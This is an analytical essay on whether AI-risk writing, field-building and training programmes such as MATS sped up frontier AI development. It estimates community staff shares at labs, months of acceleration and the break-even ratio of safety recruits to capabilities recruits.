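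The whole-lab column becomes less informative as labs grow into ordinary companies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports a fast increase in vacancies for go-to-market roles, which involve selling a product and helping customers use it. Hiring 500 salespeople would lower the community's share of a lab's staff without changing who trains the models.

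Growth can similarly change the community's share of a lab's staff if later hires differ from early ones. Suppose 90 of Anthropic's 300 employees in December 2023 had come from the community, and so had 60 of the 2,700 it added by May 2026. (The 90 and the 60 are invented, but the headcounts are Palazzolo's.) If nobody had left, the community's share would have fallen from 30% to 5%, even though its members at the lab had increased from 90 to 150. An impression of a lab that was once accurate can therefore be badly out of date.

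Counting everyone equally also hides how much the early staff matter. The first employees choose the research direction and hire the rest, and they are harder to replace. One rough way to weight them is by ownership. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's founders holds about 1.8% of the company. The three founders with public ties to effective altruism would then own 5.4% of the shares while making up about 0.15% of a staff of 2,000. Shares measure wealth better than influence over research, but they reflect that influence better than a headcount does.

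Even a perfect count would include people who would have joined anyway. If 15 capabilities researchers had belonged to a safety group, and ten would have taken the same job without it, the group brought in five. 80,000 Hours tries to make this distinction for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of promising candidates. Since 2023 the service has run 491 searches and learnt of 24 placements on which its search had some counterfactual effect. The 80,000 Hours job-board figure of 142 is for people who found their jobs there, some of whom would surely have seen the vacancy elsewhere.

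A count of staff also leaves out people the warnings discouraged from joining a lab, such as an engineer who read LessWrong and turned down OpenAI. If the warnings brought in 20 capabilities researchers and kept out 40, the count would include only the 20.

### Combining two incomplete lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many people are on neither. Ecologists do this with fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The formula is

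estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number of people on both.

Suppose a researcher has a list of 30 employees of a lab who registered for an effective altruism conference, and another list of 60 who took part in an AI safety programme. Twelve people are on both lists, so the programme list includes 40% of the conference-goers. If it also includes 40% of the lab's other employees from the community, its 60 names are 40% of the total, and the total is 150. The two lists contain 78 different people, so the researcher would infer that another 72 are on neither. At a lab with 2,000 employees, 150 would be 7.5% of the staff.

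With an overlap of only 12, sampling error alone means the true number could easily be anywhere from about 100 to 200. The researcher also needs lists from the same date. If one is from 2023 and the other from 2026, people will have left in between, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

The biggest problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Keen people go to conferences and also join programmes. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall from 150 to 90. If programme graduates tended to avoid the conference because they already knew everyone there, and the overlap were six, the estimate would rise to 300. The method also can't count people who would never appear on either list. If 100 employees had quietly given up the label after FTX and avoided everything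 connected with it, the formula would leave out all 100.

Attempts to measure the size of the effective altruism movement show how large such errors can be. About 2,500 people took the movement's 2018 survey, and 843 of them said they belonged to Giving What We Can, which had 4,400 members. The formula gives a movement of about 13,000 people. Rethink Priorities doubted this estimate because many people who sign the Giving What We Can pledge have little to do with the community afterwards, so they are unlikely to take its survey. That makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

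For the 2019 survey, which was about the same size, Rethink Priorities compared respondents with other lists. Of the respondents, 613 said they were members of the movement's online forum, which had 1,522 active accounts. With these numbers, the formula gives about 6,200, less than half the earlier figure. This estimate is probably too low, because forum users are more engaged than average and more likely to fill in the survey. Rethink Priorities therefore assumed that the survey had reached a smaller share of less engaged people, and estimated about 6,500, with a range of roughly 4,700 to 10,000.

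Among a lab's staff, the lists of conference attendees and pledge signers would probably overlap more than independent lists would, because people who are open about their ties to AI risk communities are more likely to appear on both. An estimate based on that overlap would therefore be too low. It would still be better than an informal impression, but nobody appears to have published one for any frontier lab.

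### The range the evidence allows

There is no sound count for any lab, so the best available estimate is a range. For Anthropic in early 2026, the conference figure suggests that at least 1% or 2% of the staff had some tie to effective altruism or a neighbouring group. The upper end depends on what share of the people with such ties registered. If one in five did, the total was about 150, or 7.5% of the staff. If one in ten did, it was about 300, or 15%. A much higher figure would mean that nearly everyone with ties skipped a conference in the company's home city, which seems unlikely but not absurd for busy people who no longer use the label.

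The share who had read about AI risk before joining must be higher than the share who came from AI risk communities, and could be more than half. No published source puts a limit on it. By late July 2026, 533 Anthropic employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by lab staff, but their signatures don't show where their concern came from.

The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is even thinner. The conference registrations suggest a much lower share at these two companies than at Anthropic, though their staff may have less reason to attend or to be open about it. Thiel's "half" is too vague to use even as an upper limit.

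None of these figures separates capabilities staff from the rest. The share who came from AI risk communities is probably lower among capabilities staff than among all technical staff, because people who join a lab out of concern about AI tend to look for safety jobs. But Mann and the other founders who worked on GPT-3 are a reason not to assume that it is close to zero.

A lab could settle most of this by asking staff in an internal survey which groups, programmes or authors they knew before they joined, and what they work on now. Outsiders would find it harder. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It covers how staff raise concerns, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank the companies. That promise probably makes employees more willing to reply, but it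 rules out the comparison between labs that this count would need.

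## Did risk writing speed AI up?

Even if half a lab's staff had come from AI risk communities, AGI might be no closer, because another company could have built the same systems a month later. Published guesses about the speed-up range from a week or two to several years. They differ partly because one covers only the money that followed ChatGPT, while another covers everything the rationalist community did. Nearly all of them come from online arguments, and none comes from a study.

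### The labs, the methods and the race

The case that risk writing sped AI up begins with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI risk communities helped to start all three, and each new lab gave the others a reason to hurry. People who worried about AI then did much of the work that turned language models into products. *What just happened?* (2026) describes that work in detail. Its author joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of it himself.

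OpenAI's first GPT model was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project. Amodei then pushed for much larger versions, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Meanwhile, OpenAI's safety researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred a small model with this training to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. By 2021 several researchers who cared about safety were working on WebGPT, which let a model look things up on the internet, because they thought this might make it more honest. A colleague later described ChatGPT to the essay's author as "WebGPT minus the Web".

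DeepMind came late to language models because its leaders mostly believed an intelligent machine would need a body, or at least a simulated world to act in. According to the essay, this changed when Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and told his new colleagues they had to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. In its first paper, Anthropic also described a chatbot, which it presented as a way to study alignment.

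This history weakens the common defence that someone else would have done the same work, because at all three labs that person was often another researcher who worried about AI. Each group could have been right that holding back alone would delay AI by only a few months, even if holding back together would have delayed it by years. The essay calls this "a colossal coordination failure".

The author writes that he used to defer far too readily to OpenAI and is now horrified that he did. His account is frank, though perhaps harsh. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His evidence is about researchers, some of whom would surely have worked on AI without reading about its dangers.

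### Cheap chips and rich companies

The first argument against acceleration is that computing was getting cheaper, so somebody would have tried to build enormous models even without OpenAI. Karen Hao, in her history of OpenAI, claims that the race to build them could only have started there. *What just happened?* is hard on OpenAI but rejects this claim, because Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, so many companies could have afforded a training run some years later that only a billionaire's lab would attempt in 2020. The research didn't depend on LessWrong either. Hinton and others were working on neural networks long before it existed, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind every GPT model.

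Other people may also have found the methods without the safety researchers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020, though he doesn't think such research is automatically good for the world. One commenter on the essay argues that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway, because he was a specialist in reinforcement learning who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded.

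That argument is reasonable for RLHF but weaker for the wider community. Amodei had pushed OpenAI to build GPT-3, and Schulman had written an early AI safety paper with him. A fair comparison therefore has to remove GPT-3 as well, and then it is much less clear when Schulman would have become interested.

The large companies certainly had the money. By 2022 Google also had PaLM, probably the most powerful language model in the world, but hadn't turned it into a product. Google evidently could have competed before ChatGPT prompted it to. In a passage that *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* quotes, Hao reports that many of OpenAI's own staff were sceptical about language until GPT-2 made them reconsider. Executives at a company with a profitable search engine to protect would probably have taken longer.

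### How many months did each lab add?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for DeepMind. Thiel's money probably gave it a head start of about two years, but much of its early work had little to do with the research that led to ChatGPT. Its AGI team worked for a while on a virtual world called Gaia, in which artificial creatures were meant to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another. *What just happened?* says that probably nothing came of it. DeepMind's direct effect on language models before 2020 was therefore probably a few months at most. It may have mattered much more as the rival that Musk and Altman wanted to beat.

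For OpenAI, the estimates are further apart. In a 2023 debate about whether people were criticising the company too harshly, one commenter guessed that a system like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without it. The commenter, who admitted to eyeballing the number, argued that OpenAI made two unusual bets, on scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and on human feedback, and that few organisations could have made them and fewer would have. Another participant thought that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots.

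Both estimates could be right. The six-month estimate starts in late 2022, when Google had already had more than two years to react to GPT-3. The estimate of three to seven years is for a world in which OpenAI never existed, so Google would have had no GPT-3 to react to. The second comparison is the right one for judging the effect of founding OpenAI, and Ellen's guess of at least a few years falls within the same range. But the lower end seems more plausible, since Google had the transformer, the chips and the staff.

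Anthropic differed because it joined a race that had already begun. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead, according to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*. The following year a critic guessed that nine months of competition from Anthropic had brought AGI forward by three to five months. He argued that Google was not yet a serious competitor, so OpenAI could have waited longer to improve on ChatGPT and GPT-4 without competition from Anthropic.

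This estimate looks too high. If the whole effect fell within those nine months, the field would have made twelve to fourteen months of progress in nine, mostly because a company with a weaker product offered a few features that OpenAI lacked. And if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept training large models there.

These estimates concern the labs, so they still have to be multiplied by the chance that each lab needed the AI risk community in order to exist. Every number in this table is illustrative:

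| Lab | Chance it needed the community | Months it moved the frontier | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 25% | 6 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |

The total is 15 months, and OpenAI accounts for 12 of them. The total would be about five months if OpenAI moved the frontier by only six months, and 27 months if OpenAI moved it by five years. Adding the rows is crude, because OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The table also counts the community's introductions and money, so the effect of the writing alone must be smaller, especially for DeepMind, where an introduction mattered more than any essay.

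### An earlier start and an earlier finish

Bringing ChatGPT forward by three years may bring AGI forward by less. The commenter who estimated three to seven years described two extremes. If AGI depends only on the price of computing, it arrives on the same date whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI only lets people see the intermediate systems sooner. If AGI depends only on a series of discoveries, making one of them a year early brings AGI forward by a year. The commenter thought reality was closer to the second.

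A simple model shows what happens in between. Suppose AGI needs a training run of a certain size. Once companies take large models seriously, their spending on the biggest run grows at a rate *s*, while the amount of computing each dollar buys grows at a rate *h* whether they are interested or not. If the boom starts *D* years late, then

delay in AGI = *D* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *h*).

If spending rises tenfold and the price of computing halves every two years, a boom that starts four years late delays AGI by about three years. The late starters get more computing for their money, but they still have to work up to enormous budgets. If they had the money and confidence to start with ten times the spending, the delay would be only about a year and a half. These figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out new ideas.

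It also assumes that chips would improve at the same rate without the boom, which is doubtful. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some of that money pays for better chips and more factories. The more hardware progress depends on the boom, the smaller *h* would have been without it, and the closer the delay comes to the full four years.

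The smallest published estimate is also based on investment. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* supposed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%, and guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The estimate covers only the investment ChatGPT attracted, and the commenter thought it had sped AI up in other ways too. Another participant was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into direct competition.

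The $10 billion figure now looks much too low. OpenAI's *Ten years* recalls that after ChatGPT and GPT-4, "AGI was no longer a crazy thing to consider". OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing its products as turning points, but Google's hurried response supports that description. Many companies would have increased their spending eventually, so ChatGPT caused only part of the later boom, but even a modest part would be far more than $10 billion.

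Some safety researchers thought that going faster early would slow AI down later. Christiano, quoted in *What just happened?*, compared neglected opportunities to "dry tinder". He argued that if investment stays low for now, it will jump once people see what models can do, and progress will be more sudden. The essay responds that people used this reasoning to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they happened to work on, assuming that something else would hold AI back, but nothing will if every part speeds up. In the simple model, a late start does lead to faster progress afterward, as Christiano argued, but the finish still comes later unless the late starters make up all the lost time.

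### Counting the benefits as well

Asya Bergal, who helps fund field-building, had to answer this complaint in 2026. One reader commented on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of field-building. The reader argued that if they count, field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", but wasn't sure they should count.

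Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must be as ready to credit it with its benefits, which include a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and a community that people now consult about what to do. He thought these might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

Habryka has no record of playing down the harm. In 2023, when he explained why he was closing an office for AI safety researchers (a decision also discussed in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*), he wrote that the community seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He said he would feel better about a world without any of the three labs, but was quite uncertain. In the discussion that followed, one participant put the speed-up at around five years.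 Another gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. A third said they wouldn't give up LessWrong's whole history, including its account of the alignment problem, to get five years back.

Bergal agreed with Habryka that the benefits should be counted as broadly as the harms. She doubted that a world with slower AI progress would have gained much useful time, and thought it would have faced the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". She also expected field-building to speed AI up much less in future than it had in the past, because so many other people are now interested in AI. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to projects of this kind, so she had reason to defend them. Her post doesn't list faster AI among its several examples of how field-building can do harm, which include misrepresenting ideas and empowering the wrong people.

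Speeding AI up could give people more useful time to prepare. In the simple model, if ChatGPT came four years early and AGI will come three years early, people lose three years overall but gain a year to study working language models before AGI arrives. That year could be worth more than the three, because much of the older safety research imagined machines very different from language models, and governments paid little attention to AI risk until there were working systems to look at. But if AGI will also come four years early, nobody gains extra time with the models. In either case, three or four years is a lot to lose for anyone drafting laws or negotiating treaties.

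Habryka's rule about counting is fair, but it only lets us compare two large, uncertain numbers. It also treats field-building as a single package, though nobody had to accept or reject all of it. Most of the arguments about alignment were in print before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky could have published them without introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and worried donors could have paid for safety research without investing in Anthropic. Habryka thinks some field-building is extremely good and some extremely bad. His rough test is whether it sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand what is going on.

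### Tallinn's defence of investing

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and people often ask him why someone so worried about AI invests in it. In a comment under Ellen's essay, he replied that his critics usually make the mistake of assuming AI would have come much later without his money. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that if he had refused, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He spends the proceeds on AI safety. He also pointed out that his investments pay best when AI moves quickly, which is when safety work most needs the money.

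Tallinn is probably right that someone else in Silicon Valley would have backed Anthropic, since its founders had just built GPT-3. The same defence would not have worked for DeepMind in 2010, when even Thiel's $2 million was hard to find. Tallinn also conceded that investors who cared about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, which ordinary venture capital couldn't have done.

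But Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One worried investor may be right that his money makes no difference because others would replace it, but if all the worried investors, engineers and founders act on this reasoning, they may together make a large difference that none of them intended. Tallinn noted that his policy of investing in AI and giving away the proceeds resembles those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't the only one reasoning this way.

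Tallinn cited Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he didn't endorse using the theory this way, because people differ so much that one person's choice rarely determines anyone else's. He had declined to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and thought owning shares might bias him in its favour.

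The objection holds even without the theory. Researchers at three labs could each tell themselves that a rival would build the next model anyway, and each was partly right because the others reasoned the same way. They could have talked to one another and agreed to stop, though the delay would have been shorter if Google or Meta had carried on. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's investors, because venture capitalists who had never worried about AI could have replaced all of them.

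### Worried staff inside the labs

Defenders of the three labs also argue that, if AI was coming anyway, it is better that worried people build it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier*. By late that month, 533 signatures had come from Anthropic, equal to nearly a fifth of its staff in May. A letter of that size would be harder to imagine if indifferent people had founded all the leading labs.

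The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies are concerned, but not that risk writing drew them into those companies. Some may have read *Superintelligence* at university and joined a lab because of it, but others may have started to worry only after they joined and watched the models improve. Anthropic's large share of the signatures may reflect its ties to effective altruism, but it may also reflect that signing such a letter is unlikely to hurt anyone's career there.

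Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues also requires much less sacrifice than resigning. *What just happened?* complains that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier forward. Staff can influence a company without resigning, and most of what they do will never become public. But the benefit that defenders claim depends on how much influence staff have, which the number of signatures doesn't measure. Better evidence would be a lab delaying a model or adding a safeguard because its staff insisted. A safeguard would do some good whatever other labs did, but a delay might only let them catch up.

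## Weighing safety recruits against capabilities recruits

People who run training programmes mostly accept that some of their recruits will end up making AI more powerful. They defend recruitment by arguing that the safety researchers they add do more good than the capabilities researchers do harm. The idea behind this defence is differential technological development, which *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

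### The break-even ratio

Suppose a programme adds *S* safety researchers, who each do an amount of good *s*, and *C* capabilities researchers, who each do an amount of harm *c*. The programme helps if *S* × *s* is larger than *C* × *c*, which is the same as

*S* ÷ *C* > *c* ÷ *s*.

The break-even ratio is the number of safety recruits needed to offset one capabilities recruit. If a capabilities researcher does half as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the ratio is 0.5, and a recruiting programme helps as long as it adds more than one safety researcher for every two capabilities researchers.

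*S* and *C* must count only the people the programme added, not everyone it trained. Suppose 80 graduates go into safety and 10 into capabilities, but only 10 of the safety group and 8 of the capabilities group would not have entered those fields without the programme. The ratio to compare with the break-even ratio is then 10/8, or 1.25, not 80/10, or 8.

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, argued that most MATS participants would have worked in AI or machine learning even without the program, because the median participant was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. If he is right, *C* is small, and it could be negative if MATS diverted some participants from capabilities work.

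### The published guesses

In the same post, from May 2023, Kidd estimated that one more median MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. He considered it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and by his lowest estimate one safety researcher would offset five of them.

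By 2026 he was much more optimistic. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he said the break-even point was probably closer to one median safety researcher per hundred median capabilities researchers, though he thought one per ten "isn't crazy". He didn't explain the change. One possible reason is that the labs have grown, and an extra engineer adds less to a team of a thousand than to a team of fifty. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year after 2022.

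The 2023 post *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (CB stands for community building) was written by an organiser of university groups who had helped set up an AI safety group at MIT. The organiser guessed that recruitment would still be beneficial if it produced more than ten median capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which is a break-even ratio below 0.1. When a reader asked what the groups were actually producing, the organiser guessed between 1:10 and 1:50, with a best guess of 1:20.

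This second guess compares how much median capabilities research and how much median safety research university groups bring about. It is an estimate of *C* ÷ *S*, not of how many safety researchers it takes to offset one capabilities researcher. The notation is also confusing, because the organiser's 1:10 puts capabilities first and Kidd's puts safety first.

One reader would have been surprised if the groups' record was even as good as 1:10. Another knew people who had gone through such groups and ended up in capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs. A third suggested that a programme should at least avoid worsening the field's existing ratio, which they put at about 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

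The table puts all these guesses in the same units, safety recruits per capabilities recruit.

| Source | Needed to break even | Actually produced |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd, 2023 | 0.1 to 0.2 | not given |
| University organiser, 2023 | below 0.1 | 10 to 50 |
| Reader of the organiser's post | 0.05 | not given |
| Kidd, 2026 | 0.01, perhaps 0.1 | 8 |

Nobody measured *s* or *c*, so these are all judgements. The organiser admitted not really trusting the numbers. Most of the guesses also come from people who recruit for a living, or used to, and would find it awkward to conclude that recruitment does harm.

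Kidd's remark about image generation may well describe the median AI researcher in the world, but that researcher is the wrong comparison for MATS graduates who work on capabilities. Two of the three who told the programme they did such work were on pretraining at Anthropic. A graduate who joins a frontier lab's pretraining team probably speeds AI up much more than the median researcher does.

### From 10:1 to 7:1

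Before Kidd joined the 2026 discussion, another commenter defended MATS with a hypothetical example. In it, the world starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS then sends 500 people into each field, a split the commenter considered very pessimistic, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7:1.

The arithmetic is right, but the test is very easy to pass. Adding people improves the ratio whenever the newcomers are less skewed towards capabilities than the existing field. A programme that sent 4,900 people into capabilities and 500 into safety would still bring the ratio down slightly, to 9.9:1, though hardly anyone would call it a safety programme. The test also gets easier as the imbalance gets worse. In a field with a ratio of 100:1, a programme could send 99 people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety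 and still pass.

Judging a programme this way means assuming that the break-even ratio equals the field's current ratio of safety to capabilities staff, which is 0.1 in the example. Diminishing returns could justify that assumption. If a 1% increase in safety staff does exactly as much good as a 1% increase in capabilities staff does harm, then one safety researcher in a field of 1,000 offsets ten capabilities researchers in a field of 10,000. But most of the disagreement is about whether the two percentages are equally important, and the commenter gave no reason to think they are.

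The headcounts are uncertain too. *ai safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, close to the invented 1,000, but only about 600 of them did technical work. Kidd's estimate for the whole field is 2,000 to 4,000. If the 10,000 were correct, the current ratio could be between 2.5:1 and 17:1.

The commenter also thought capabilities researchers who know about safety might do some good, because they are slightly more likely to change their minds and switch fields. They might also use safety researchers' insights to build better products. The commenter guessed the good would outweigh the harm, which would make *c* smaller for MATS graduates than for other engineers at the same lab.

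### Does safety research need people or time?

A programme can improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers and still leave less time before AGI. Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. Adding 500 to the commenter's 10,000 would bring AGI forward by nearly six months. Over the remaining nine and a half years, 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 person-years of work, 43% more than the 10,000 person-years done without the programme. Six months is probably too high, since progress also depends on chips and money.

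That is an excellent trade if safety research mainly lacks people, and possibly a terrible one if it mainly lacks time. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues that time is the main constraint. He imagines that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which extra people can't speed up because each idea builds on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the world gets all 900 of the other person-years in exchange.

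With the numbers Soares chose to make his point, losing six months would do no harm, because 25 and a half years would still be enough. But nobody knows how long the slowest piece of research will take or when AGI will arrive, so losing even one month could mean the research isn't finished in time.

Readers raised several objections. One wanted Soares to quantify the harm, because almost everything people do changes the date of AGI slightly, and other effects, such as the attitudes of the people developing AI, may be larger. Another asked whether building AGI also has slow steps that nobody can speed up. If it does, and safety researchers speed up only the work that can be divided among many people, they may not bring AGI forward by much. A third thought researchers wouldn't need a complete theory if they had practical methods for controlling each generation of AI and could use that generation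 to help with the next.

MATS has taken the opposite side from Soares in practice. In a reply under *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, its staff said that since summer 2022 they had tried to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent. They agreed that slower, more careful research would make sense if AGI were further away. Working in parallel is a reasonable response to short timelines, but it means MATS mostly supplies the kind of research that Soares thinks is least scarce.

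### Safety research that speeds AI up

The formula assumes that safety researchers do only good, which Kidd himself doesn't believe. In Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he compared to steering a plane. Once people saw that the plane would land where they wanted, they were willing to board it, and then they wanted a faster engine.

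Suppose a safety researcher also speeds AI up by a fraction *k* of what a capabilities researcher does. If *r* is the original break-even ratio, the programme now needs

*S* ÷ *C* > *r* ÷ (1 − *k* × *r*).

If *k* is a half and *r* is 0.1, the number of safety recruits needed rises only from 0.1 to 0.105. If *r* is 1, the number doubles from 1 to 2. If *r* is 2, each safety researcher does as much harm as good, and no number of them would be enough. The objection therefore hardly matters to someone who accepts Kidd's figures, but it can be decisive for someone who thinks capabilities research is very harmful.

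Researchers can try to keep *k* low. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika recommend that researchers check whether a new safety method also improves general performance, for example at recognising images or playing Atari games. The check is worth making, but it would have missed much of the effect of human feedback, because human feedback sped AI up partly by attracting customers and investors.

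The value of *s* may also be lower than it looks. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked the models' general capabilities. A researcher who improves such a score may only have made the model more capable. The correlation doesn't show that any particular safety project sped AI up, though, because larger models would do better on these tests even if nobody worked on safety.

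One participant in the 2026 discussion worried about alignment research that works on today's models but doesn't lead to methods that would work on much more capable ones. Such research may do little except make AI easier to sell. If half of the 80 safety researchers in the earlier example did this kind of work and were counted with the 10 capabilities researchers, the totals would be 40 in safety and 50 in capabilities.

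### One founder against hundreds of recruits

Kidd and the organiser both compared median researchers, but a programme's total effect depends on the mean, which can be very different from the median when a few people do most of the important work. Kidd thinks most capabilities researchers do pointless things, and a participant in the 2026 discussion thinks most work in any field, including alignment, is useless. If both are right, the median researcher on either side has an effect close to zero, and the ratio of the two effects is a poor guide to a programme's total effect.

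The next table gives an invented example. A programme adds 80 people to safety work and 10 to capabilities work, and each ordinary safety recruit does one unit of good. In the third column, one of the ten capabilities recruits starts a frontier lab that does as much harm as 2,000 ordinary capabilities researchers. That is a fifth of the commenter's figure of 10,000.

| Break-even ratio for ordinary recruits | Net good without a founder | Net good with a founder | Chance of a founder that would cancel the expected benefit |
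|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 60 | none is high enough |
| 0.1 | 79 | −121 | 40% |
| 1 | 70 | −1,929 | 3.5% |

At a ratio of 0.1, one founder outweighs all 80 safety recruits. At a ratio of 1, a 3.5% chance of producing a founder is enough to make the programme harmful in expectation, yet typically at least 27 of 28 such programmes would produce no founder and would look like successes. Counting graduates is therefore a poor way to detect this harm.

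Safety work has founders too. Kidd listed three teams or organisations that MATS alumni had started by May 2023, including Apollo Research. If one of the 80 safety recruits founded something worth 150 ordinary recruits, the −121 in the table would become 28. It also isn't always clear which side a founder belongs on. One of Anthropic's investors would count Amodei and his colleagues as safety founders, but Ellen would count them as capabilities founders.

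A programme that selects people for their concern about AI probably produces more founders of safety organisations than of frontier labs. MATS began in December 2021, after DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. The best-known examples of harmful founders are therefore much stronger evidence against the books, conferences and introductions of earlier years than against today's training programmes.

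### Which assumptions matter most

If a programme really adds eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, the conclusion is the same whether the break-even ratio is 0.01 or 0.2, the range of Kidd's guesses. Leaving founders aside, the programme does harm only if one capabilities recruit does more harm than eight safety recruits do good. That will seem absurd to someone who thinks the labs could easily hire an equally good engineer instead, but perhaps not to someone who agrees with Soares that safety research needs decades of uninterrupted work, because then even a short delay could be worth more than many extra researchers.

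The value of time therefore matters more than the exact ratio of recruits. The next most important factor is what graduates would have done without the programme. Accounting for this could reduce the ratio from eight to 1.25, and a capabilities recruit would then need to do only slightly more harm than a safety recruit does good to cancel out the benefit. For the writing that reached the founders of the labs, the result depends mostly on those few people. The estimate of how many ordinary readers went into safety work could be off by a factor of two without changing the result.

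## What training programmes, career advisers and funders changed

Kidd wrote his May 2023 post in reply to critics who said that programmes such as MATS trained more people than the field could employ, fed AI hype by training people who went on to capabilities work, and filled the field with newcomers who deferred too readily to others. He accepted that all three were real problems and listed what MATS was doing about each. Since then MATS has relaxed some of its safeguards, 80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at frontier labs, and a major funder has defended field-building in public. None of them appears to have tested whether its measures keep anyone out of capabilities work.

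### The barriers MATS put up

MATS tried to attract people who were already worried about AI. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on LessWrong and the effective altruism forum, and on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and an introductory AI safety course. An engineer who had never thought about AI risk was unlikely to hear of MATS. But worry about AI doesn't keep people out of capabilities work, as Mann's first job at OpenAI shows.

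MATS was already advertising more widely when Kidd described this policy. For its summer 2023 round it also used Twitter and the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. By January 2026 it had sponsored NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and several podcasts, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution. Wider advertising may not be worse, because somebody who hears about MATS at NeurIPS probably works in machine learning already, and MATS could be taking that person away from capabilities work. A physics student who finds MATS on LessWrong might otherwise never have considered working at an AI lab. MATS has asked people how they heard of it (381 answered on one form in 2023), so it could compare the later careers of people who came from each source.

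Kidd also counted low pay as a barrier. MATS paid its participants much less than an industry internship would have, though more than a comparable academic post. Three months of low pay should put off people who mainly want money at the start, but it doesn't change their incentives afterwards. Kidd roughly estimated in 2026 that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earned about $350,000 a year, and that the labs paid their safety staff as well as their other staff. If he is right, a graduate has no financial reason to move from a lab's safety team to its pretraining team, but a strong one to leave a non-profit for a lab.

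In 2023 MATS also required participants to know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished the introductory course. Kidd pointed out that MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp, didn't require this. If some people build AI because they have heard only half the argument, this requirement was the most promising of the barriers, because it ensured that participants had heard the other half. MATS has since relaxed it. Kidd said in 2026 that selection put little weight on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors didn't ask for it, and that this might be a weakness. MATS still runs seminars to fill the gaps, but only after it has chosen its fellows.

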